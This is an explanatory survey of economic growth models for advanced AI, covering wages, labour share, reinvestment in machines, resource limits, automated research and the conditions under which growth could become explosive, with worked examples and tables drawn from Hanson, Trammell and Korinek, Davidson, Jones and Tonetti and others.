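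New technology also raises the limit on wages. Since Z multiplies the whole sum, a worker's pay becomes Z × A × the compute they free, and in this example pay grows by 10% a year. Smith could therefore be right that pay keeps rising, though better technology would be the cause. The labour share still goes to zero because output grows faster, by 40% a year.

Growth in Restrepo's model is fast but steady. He concludes that AI research need not cause explosive growth, since that would require an explosion in compute. But he takes the growth of compute as given. Nobody in the model sets aside output to build data centres, and a richer economy builds them no faster than a poor one. If owners spent a constant share of output on new compute at a constant price, the feedback exponent would exceed one and the same research equation would produce explosive growth.

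### What the results depend on

Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns to scale, because some inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may stay scarce however capable AI becomes. If the pool of compute had a weight of 0.8 in output and a fixed stock of minerals had a weight of 0.2, doubling the pool would raise output by 74%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were below one, growth would eventually stop. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of energy, land and other scarce inputs.

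The result that the labour share falls is more robust. As long as a finite amount of compute can do any job, no worker can earn more than the compute that would replace them. Workers' total income therefore cannot exceed H/Q times the income of compute, whatever the returns to scale. On timing, Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that the labour share falls a lot within a century of AGI, from about 60% of income to perhaps 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it falls below 1%.

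Some of the discussants' evidence that AGI could be far off is already out of date. In October 2025 they cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16%. By that December an AI system had scored 75% on the test's public tasks for under $8 each (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if costs halved every year. Costs for text have fallen much faster than that, with Econlib citing a 280-fold drop in two years for a model of fixed ability.

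The evidence better supports their doubts about the supply of compute. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2015–2018, and without such gains, more compute costs proportionally more money. The world's stock of AI compute still tripled in 2025, but largely because companies spent more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while the largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70%. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to build models in which the economy has to produce its own compute.

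## Machines that build more machines

If computers can do workers' jobs, an economy can expand its workforce by spending some of its output on computers. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modeled how this would affect growth and wages. In his model, people consume part of output and spend the rest on computers and other capital, such as factories. Computers can either assist workers or replace them, and the price of a computer halves every two years regardless of what happens in the rest of the economy.

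### Hanson's machine workers

Each job in the model makes the others more valuable. A computer that keeps a shop's accounts, for instance, makes a good salesperson worth more. People do the jobs where their advantage over computers is largest, and computers do the rest. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise along with output per person. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Once computers do most jobs, employers pay a person little more than the cost of a machine that does the same work, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. Wages can keep rising only if some jobs remain very hard for computers, or if the owners of capital want services that only humans can provide.

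The changeover could be quick. Suppose all jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and the advantage three quarters of the way up the ranking is three times the advantage a quarter of the way up. If output per person also grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all kinds of work to doing three quarters in four years.

Hanson compares growth before and after the changeover by giving each input a weight, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Labour has a weight of 0.25, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5%. After the changeover, labour's weight passes to computers.

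| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of computers | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Growth before counting reinvestment | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| Multiplier from reinvestment | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Growth of output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |

Growth before reinvestment comes from better technology, more people and cheaper computers. Reinvestment multiplies this growth because extra output buys extra capital, which makes more output. The multiplier is 1/(1 − w), where w is the combined weight of everything that output can buy. The value of w is 0.52 while people do the work and 0.77 once machines do it.

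Most of the tenfold rise in growth comes from the falling price of computers. If the price never fell, Hanson's formula would give growth of 2.9% before the changeover and 4.3% after it. If it fell in line with Epoch AI's estimate that AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, growth after the changeover would be 35%.

When output grows by 45% a year, the number of machine workers grows by about 80%, because firms spend more on them each year and each one costs less. A machine's earnings and a human's wage both halve every two years. Hanson notes that people could still become richer if they kept a constant share of the capital.

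He calls his parameters conservative, but in his model firms also build machines instantly and machines never wear out. Small adjustments change some results a great deal. If people keep jobs with a weight of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In another version, technology and computer prices improve with production experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating.

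Hanson argued that such growth rates were not absurd, because his projection from long-run economic history gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one to two years. He stressed that the projection was uncertain, and the shift has not happened. At recent growth rates, the world economy takes about two decades to double.

### Output in proportion to capital

The modern version does not require a falling price. Trammell and Korinek's 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics* starts from a self-replicating economy, where the growth rate is the saving rate times A, the annual output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. If A is 0.5 and depreciation is 10%, the economy grows 5% a year when people save 30% of output and 30% a year when they save 80%.

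If A rises by 2% a year while saving stays at 30%, the stock of machines grows by 5% a year at the start, 12% in year 20 and 30% in year 50. After 50 years it is about 2,500 times its original size, compared with 12 times if A had stayed the same. Growth accelerates, but it could become explosive only if A rose faster as the machines multiplied, for example because they did research.

Trammell and Korinek expect firms to direct their research toward making machines more productive once machines can operate without workers. Until now, technology that makes workers more productive has tended to be more profitable, because labour has been the scarce input.

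The stock of machines can grow faster than consumption if machines replace workers in making machines but not in making consumer goods. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer goods is exactly one and machines have a weight of one third, a machine stock growing by 30% a year raises consumption by 10% a year, and labour's share of income from those goods stays the same. With an elasticity below one, the supply of labour would continue to limit consumption. Trammell and Korinek found little evidence up to 2025 of a boom in self-replicating capital in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

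Even if progress in AI stalled, economic growth alone would eventually make full automation profitable, as long as robots that could do any job could be built at some price. Capital accumulation and better technology raise wages until a robot that was once too expensive to replace a worker becomes worth buying. In Trammell and Korinek's model, this happens when capital per worker exceeds the price of a robot multiplied by α/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If a robot cost $1 million and α were one third, firms would start buying robots once they had $500,000 of capital per worker.

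Better robots can lower wages without taking anyone's job directly. Suppose one industry uses only robots and another uses workers with equipment. When robots become more productive, investors shift money from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, so workers have less equipment to work with. If equipment has a weight of one third in the second industry's production, doubling the productivity of robots lowers wages by 29%, unless the workers' technology improves enough to offset the loss.

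### Land and energy

Machines need land, energy and minerals as well as other machines. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed natural resource, W, to the fully automated economy:

Y = A × K^a × W^(1−a)

Here A is the general level of technology. The power a is the share of income that goes to everything investment can increase, and owners of natural resources receive the rest. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth, g, is the growth of technology plus a times itself. Solving g = g_A + a × g gives

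g = g_A / (1 − a)

This is the same multiplier as in Hanson's model. Before automation, the feedback exponent a is about 0.33, because investment cannot produce workers, and technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. Once machines can do all work, a rises to 0.95 if natural resources earn 5% of income, and the same technology growth gives output growth of 20%. If resources earned 10% of income, output growth would be 10%, and if they earned 20%, it would be 5%. Technology has to keep improving to sustain these rates, because a is still below one and growth from reinvestment alone would slowly fade.

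The economy could take more than a century to get near the 20%. The next table uses Trammell and Korinek's equations but is not their result. It starts with machines that produce output worth half their value each year and depreciate by 10% a year.

| Years after full automation | Growth with 30% saving | Growth with 80% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 23.8% |
| 100 | 14.8% | 21.7% |
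| 200 | 18.6% | 20.4% |

For decades, growth depends mostly on how much people save and how productive machines are. The resource share determines where it ends up.

5% may be a safe figure for the future. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than that today and that their share shows no appreciable upward trend. They add that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the crust, so people could mine and refine more of them with enough energy.

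But a resource's share of income stays constant as capital grows only if the elasticity of substitution between the two is one. Estimates of this elasticity for energy are often much lower than one over short periods and rise over longer ones. Trammell and Korinek infer that the share has stayed low because people kept developing ways to get more out of each unit of resources. In the example below, resources start with 5% of income, and both their quantity and the technology stay fixed.

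| Machines | Output if elasticity is 1 | Resource share | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Resource share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 5% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 79 | 5% | 17 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 708 | 5% | 19.6 | 98% |

Resources' share of income today is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to determine which one we are in. With the lower elasticity, 0.5, output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level unless technology uses resources more efficiently. Near that limit, extra machines add almost nothing. If machines could not substitute for resources at all, output would stop growing as soon as they had used up any spare resources. At an elasticity of 0.5, though, the economy still becomes nearly seven times as large before resources take much more than a third of income, which supports Trammell and Korinek's view that a resource limit need not prevent a long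 period of fast growth.

Faster growth would reach physical limits sooner. If energy use grew in proportion to output, a 5,000-fold increase would take about 175 years at 5% annual growth and 47 years at 20%.

### The race between automation and capital

How workers fare on the way to full automation depends on whether there is enough capital to complement their labor. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks that complement one another. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do a growing fraction of them, and in those tasks one unit of capital produces as much as one worker.

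Workers earn more than machines as long as labour is scarce. With ten units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks. Beyond that point there isn't enough human-only work for everyone, so some people do the same tasks as machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Wages start to fall somewhat before that point. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio of capital to labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about four fifths of tasks, then drop by about 85%.

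As automation makes labour less scarce, new capital restores that scarcity. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year and that depreciation is 10%. Under full automation, households choose to save 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 18% a year. Much of this growth comes from the assumed productivity of capital. If a unit of capital produced 0.2 units a year, the same household preferences would give growth of only 3%.

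Now let machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so that some always remain. Korinek and Suh's formulas, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, give these long-run results:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| 18% | 0% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages fall to what a unit of capital earns |

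Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9%, because there is plenty of capital to put into the newly automated tasks. Beyond that rate, capital grows too slowly to supply those tasks, and faster automation slows wage growth. The first row resembles the past century in rich countries, so on these numbers automation could speed up ninefold before a further increase slowed wage growth.

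These results hold only if there are always tasks left for humans. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. When Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete. When they simulate it within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages fall sharply at first, then start growing again around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

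A fixed resource can let automation outpace capital accumulation where it otherwise would not. Korinek and Suh give minerals 10% of income and hold technology constant, so capital eventually stops accumulating, as the formula g_A/(1 − a) implies when g_A is zero. Automation then overtakes capital, however slowly tasks are automated. Even if machines take over just 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about ten years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25 years.

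Economy-wide wages can hide large differences between occupations. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for 2030, where capital is slow to adjust and AI affects only cognitive work, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher.

### Agent World and Tool World

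*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, compares two extremes to examine how much faster an economy would grow if it let AI agents work on their own. In "Tool World", AI helps human researchers but does no work independently. In "Agent World", AI agents also do research and produce goods and services themselves, and firms can get more agents by buying compute.

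In both worlds, capital has a weight of 0.35 in output and labour has a weight of 0.65. Agents in Agent World add to the number of workers. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on compute, and the number of agents is proportional to the amount of compute. The price of compute falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, each unit of compute also supports more agents as the price falls. This is how Sytsma represents agents helping to create other agents.

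Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the unknown values at random from wide ranges. Spending on compute could be from 0.3% to 10% of output. One agent could do the work of one to ten people in production, and the number of agents per unit of compute could vary a thousandfold.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth |
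|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows faster than Tool World by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median run. Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP in 2045 averages about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a minority of runs with extremely fast growth raise that average. If both economies grew at their median rates, Agent World's GDP would be 1.7 times Tool World's. Tool World finishes slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, because agents in those runs are inefficient and compute is scarce.

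The size of the gap depends most on how many agents a unit of compute can run and what share of output the economy reinvests in compute. Both also appear in the simpler formula, where growth depends on A and the saving rate.

Sytsma acknowledges that the gap is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. The model assumes that agents are safe, are perfect substitutes for people, and are never less productive than an average worker. It leaves out energy limits and the disruption that mass automation could cause. Sytsma calculates that benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make Tool World the better choice through 2045.

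Tool World is also a weak comparison because its AI raises output only by helping researchers. Including tools that directly made nurses or accountants more productive would narrow the gap. And because agents in Agent World do both research and ordinary work, we can't tell from the 3.8 points how much growth would come from a larger machine workforce alone.

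## AI that speeds up research

Owners of AI can also spend its earnings on research that improves it. If research doubles the work that software gets out of each chip, the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling then comes sooner if it takes less than twice as much research as the last one, and later if it takes more.

### The ideas production function

Economists describe research with an ideas production function, which gives the speed of technological progress for a given amount of research. Trammell and Korinek use the standard form:

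growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is research effort (the number of researchers at work, human or artificial), and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It has the same meaning in Restrepo's research equation, where λ is 1.

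Progress stays steady if research effort grows β/λ times as fast as technology. This ratio, b, measures how strongly returns to research diminish, and 1/b is the return to research. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimated return of about one third for the whole economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% for every 1% improvement in technology. In the leading economies, technology has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century while the number of researchers has grown greatly.

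Aghion and colleagues discuss two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. AI might overcome this, since it can absorb far more of what is known than any person can. The other is that people find the easy ideas first, which leaves the harder ones. AI would be better at finding those, but it would not increase the number of ideas left to find.

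### Why automating research may not be enough

Aghion and colleagues worked out when growth becomes explosive if machines do part of the work in both production and research. In Trammell and Korinek's restatement, with the number of people fixed, the economy has two equations:

Y = A × K^α

growth rate of A = K^ξ / A^β

Here α is the weight of capital in production and ξ is its weight in research. Both rise as machines take over more tasks. With a constant saving rate, capital again keeps pace with output in the long run, which makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the second equation gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(ξ/(1−α) − β), which rises with A if

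ξ/(1 − α) > β

Growth is then explosive. This can happen without full automation of either production or research. If α, ξ and β are all 0.5, the left side is 1 and the condition holds easily.

But a β of 0.5 is far more favourable than the economy-wide estimate. Suppose instead that λ is 1, β is 3, capital has its present weight of one third in production, and machines do all research, so ξ is 1. The left side is then 1.5, half of what it needs to be. When technology doubles, output, capital and research effort all rise 2.8-fold. Keeping progress at its old pace would take eight times the effort, so technology's growth rate falls to about a third of what it was. Even with all research automated, explosive growth would require enough automation of production to raise capital's weight there above two thirds.

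Trammell and Korinek still expect automated research to matter. In their version, it raises the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half, possibly after a large temporary surge. They calculate that if software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. The surge could also help people discover sooner how to automate production, and that automation would then sustain fast growth.

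The economy-wide estimate may also be too pessimistic for AI. The average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research, whereas a company can copy its best AI researcher. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that removes this effect and finds a return of three fifths instead of one third. With that return, the left side of the condition in the example reaches 90% of the required value. They also note that returns vary widely between fields and appear much higher in computing.

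### Two feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues build their model on these differences between fields, separating research on AI software, research on chips, and all other research. In what they call the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in the others. For instance, better chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, research raises output and the extra output pays for more research.

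Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S/b_S + f_H/b_H + f_A/((1 − a) × b_A) > 1

Each f is an automation share, the fraction of the work that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in chip (hardware) research and f_A in all other research. Each b measures how strongly returns diminish in its field of research. The weight of ordinary capital in production is a, usually about one third.

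The amount of AI labour depends on how much the economy spends on chips, how much computing power each dollar buys, and how much work software does with each unit of computing power. To see where the condition comes from, suppose the amount of AI labour rises by 1%.

1. Software research effort rises by f_S%, which supports a further improvement in software of f_S/b_S%.
2. In the same way, the computing power that a dollar buys rises by f_H/b_H%.
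3. Other technology improves by f_A/b_A%. This raises output by 1/(1 − a) times as much, through the same reinvestment multiplier as in Hanson's model.
4. AI labour also helps to produce goods and services, which raises output by f_Y%. Spending on chips grows with output.

Adding these up gives the next increase in AI labour. If it is more than 1%, each round is larger than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues' baseline values are 1 for b_S, 0.2 for b_H and 3.1 for b_A. The contributions to the sum then differ greatly:

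| Work | Contribution if AI does all of it |
|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 |
| Software research | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 |
| All other research | 0.48 |

Dividing 1 by the relevant contributions gives the automation share at which growth becomes explosive:

| Where AI does the work | Share it must exceed |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
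| Software research only | 100% |
| All other research only | Impossible |

Software research alone can only reach the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same boundary for an economy with fixed compute, where fully automated software research leads to an explosion only if its return is greater than 1.

A little automation elsewhere is enough to cross the threshold. If AI does all software research and 5% of everything else, the sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.02, or 1.32. If b_S were 2 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.82 and growth would not explode. In this example, growth explodes only if b_S is below about 1.5.

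The low thresholds for chips depend on a b_H of 0.2, which matches Trammell and Korinek's observation that the semiconductor research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. Using this ratio assumes that the industry's own researchers made all of the progress, although some of it may have come from discoveries in other fields. Past returns may also overstate future ones, since progress in microprocessors has slowed. If b_H were 1, AI would have to do all chip research, not just 20%, for that field to reach the threshold by itself. But the case with full software automation and 5% elsewhere would still pass, at 1.12, so that result depends much more on software.

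### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also simulate this case, with values based on trends in AI progress. The simulated economy reaches a singularity, the date at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

A simplified version of the model, which is not Davidson and colleagues' own simulation, gives a similar date and shows how sensitive that date is. At the start, software becomes three times as efficient each year, chips become 30% more cost-effective and other technology improves by 1%. The simplified version assumes that the number of human researchers stays fixed, λ is 1, the stocks of capital and chips always keep up with output, and AI does all software research from the first day.

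| b_S | Automation outside software research | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 5% | About 30 |
| 2 | 5% | Never |

A modest change in b_S moves the date of the singularity by decades. The starting pace matters less. If software efficiency initially doubled each year instead of tripling, the singularity would come after about seven years instead of 5.5.

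In this version, output grows by about 9% a year from the first day. AI does only 5% of the work of producing goods and services, but output grows this fast because the amount of AI labour more than quadruples each year. The model assumes that this work keeps the same weight in the economy however abundant AI labour becomes. Growth would be slower if that weight fell. The model also assumes that new chips and factories appear as soon as output can pay for them, so construction delays would postpone the singularity.

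AI's abilities might also grow unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lagged, for example if there was too little data to train AI for other kinds of work. Software efficiency would then rise very fast, but output would barely respond and the economic loop would stay weak.

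### Estimating returns to software research

Researchers usually estimate the return to research, 1/b_S, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing steadily. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues took the compute needed for a given level of performance to fall to a third each year while research effort tripled, which makes the two growth rates roughly equal and the return about 1.

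Neither number is well known. The estimates of software progress that they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. With research effort tripling each year, these would put b_S between 2.7 and 0.5. Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, and companies do not publish what they spend on each. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than before, the same progress implies a lower return on that effort.

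*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones from Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which argues that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. The last two columns of the table apply Davidson and colleagues' condition to each return, assuming that all software research and 5% of everything else are automated. A result above 1 means explosive growth.

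| Estimate | Return to research (range) | Condition at central estimate | Condition at low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Tadepalli, recent AI models | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.39 | 0.77 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 2.21 | 1.39 |
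| Forethought, several fields | 1–4 | – | 1.32 |

Every central estimate of returns is above 0.68, the threshold for an explosion once AI does 5% of the work elsewhere, though three of the ranges extend below it. The estimate for chess would fall short if software were the only loop, because the threshold would then be 1. Under Tadepalli's distribution, returns have a 56% chance of exceeding 1 and about an 85% chance of exceeding 0.68. The economic loop and chip research therefore make an explosion considerably more likely, as long as AI can do all software research.

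Tadepalli's own model keeps compute and the number of researchers fixed and does not assume full automation. It requires software progress to let AI do more work per chip and keep taking over the research tasks that still need people. He estimates the pace of this automation from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that it is probably fast enough. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations. Both requirements hold in 49% of them, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

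Part of the problem is deciding whether to measure efficiency in training or in running models. A method that makes a model cheaper to train may not make it cheaper to run, and running costs determine how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that most existing estimates use training efficiency and that nobody knows whether returns are similar for the two. Tadepalli starts from the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, which is closer to what is needed to model growth. Those data cover a short period and few models, so he combines them with three estimates based on training.

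The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help far more at large scale than at small. Part of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from extra compute. If so, returns to research would be lower in an economy where software improves while the stock of chips stays the same.

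Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers without chips for experiments might achieve little. Tadepalli leaves this limit out of his model. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments have been inconclusive. The essay *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists this dependence on compute and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms as main reasons some experts doubt that the loop would become explosive.

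Returns may also fall as software approaches its limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential. Researchers can double its efficiency once, but they can't improve it further.

They also estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI's abilities with an index that combines many test scores. Raising the index by one point requires roughly 15% more software efficiency, which, with a return of 1, requires 15% more research effort. For progress to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9% since coding agents came out, and that it is rising. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, so recent progress still depends on growth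 in compute and staff.

### Whether research can run in parallel

Data on past research mainly show the ratio of β to λ. Trammell and Korinek warn that we cannot use these data to determine whether both are high or both are low. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers makes progress a thousand times faster at first. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the ratio is the same, but a thousandfold increase only doubles the speed.

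In Davidson and colleagues' condition, the ratio determines whether growth becomes explosive, and λ affects how soon that happens. In the simplified version above, if λ is 0.5 in every field and the b values stay the same, the singularity comes after 11 years instead of 5.5. If λ is 0.1, it comes after 55 years.

Some models put a limit on the speed of progress. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra researchers eventually have nothing useful to do. Automation would then bring progress to its maximum speed sooner, but could not raise that maximum.

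Trammell and Korinek think that AI may waste less research effort than people do. Human brains exchange information slowly, whereas a company can combine computing power into one larger AI system instead of adding separate researchers. Better technology might also raise the maximum speed of research over time, but they consider it an open question whether it would rise fast enough for explosive growth.

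Research may also need information that comes only from economic activity, such as how a product performs in use or what people learn on the job. In that case, useful research could grow only about as fast as the economy, however many virtual researchers there were.

### When new ideas become obsolete too quickly

Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from the results. Suppose an improvement costs $20 million to develop and earns $10 million a year until a competitor finds something better. If that takes five years, the company earns $50 million and the investment is worthwhile. If AI helps a competitor do it in one year, the company earns only $10 million and loses money, unless AI has also cut the research cost by more than half.

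Aghion and colleagues show how speeding up research with AI could slow growth. In their example, innovation has two steps, and machines can do the first but people must do the second. As AI speeds up the first step, each innovation becomes obsolete sooner, while the human step still costs as much as before. Companies therefore invest less in the human step, and overall growth can fall. In the extreme case where each innovation is immediately followed by the next, human research earns no profit.

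Full automation of research doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Trammell and Korinek point out that in some older growth models, growth does not explode even though research uses only capital. Investors in those models fund an innovation only if they expect to recover their money before the next one arrives.

The objection is weaker for an AI company that uses its discoveries in its own research. Better software helps it make the next improvement even if a competitor soon catches up, although competition still limits what it can charge. Aghion and colleagues suggest that companies might also protect their profits by keeping discoveries secret instead of patenting them. But secrecy would stop one company's discoveries from speeding up research elsewhere, which would weaken the technological loop.

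## Tasks that stay slow

The explosion condition for automated research assumes each kind of work has a fixed weight in the economy, however abundant its output becomes. But when tasks complement one another, whatever AI produces in abundance becomes cheap and earns a smaller share of income, and production depends more and more on the tasks that are still slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth to this effect.

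### One fast task and one slow task

Suppose output requires two equally weighted tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 1 / (0.5/F + 0.5/S)

F is the output of the fast task and S the output of the slow one. Both start at 1, so Y does too. If F becomes infinite while S stays at 1, the first term disappears and Y only doubles. If 90% of tasks are fast, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and Y can rise to 10.

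| Output of each fast task | Total, half of tasks fast | Slow tasks' share of income | Total, 90% of tasks fast | Slow tasks' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% | 1.82 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 5.26 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 9.17 | 92% |
| Infinite | 2 | 100% | 10 | 100% |

These limits apply only if nobody changes jobs. If people did all the work at first and then moved into the tenth of tasks that stay slow, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and the limit would rise from 10 to 100.

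In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and calculate what would happen if AI did certain kinds of work in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and by less than 1% at their preferred value of 0.3. They assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 19% at 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a later article by Jones, also gives 19%, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. The same formula gives that result if the elasticity is 0.2.

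The 19% figure leaves out how the economy would adjust. If the displaced office workers did the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48%. If reinvestment then raised the capital stock in proportion to output, GDP would be 2.7 times as large as before. Neither of these extensions is Jones and Tonetti's. Slow tasks still limit output, but the limit is much higher once workers have moved and capital has grown.

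### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. In their accounting, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later because the machine keeps improving while the worker mostly doesn't.

No official statistics measure the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle perform, then rated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over an average of about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

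Total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year over that period. Jones and Tonetti find that machines contributed about 1.3 points of this, while all other sources, including people's improvement at given tasks, together subtracted about 0.1 points. The machines' contribution is the 3.6 percentage points a year by which they improved faster than people, multiplied by capital's share of income, 0.35.

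They then suppose that firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, while the machines kept improving at their historical rate. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, so productivity would have risen by no more than about 12% over 73 years, instead of 140%. The machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two thirds would have limited output.

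The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the measured advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The lost share of growth also varies with the elasticity, from at least 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A loss above 100% would mean that productivity fell.

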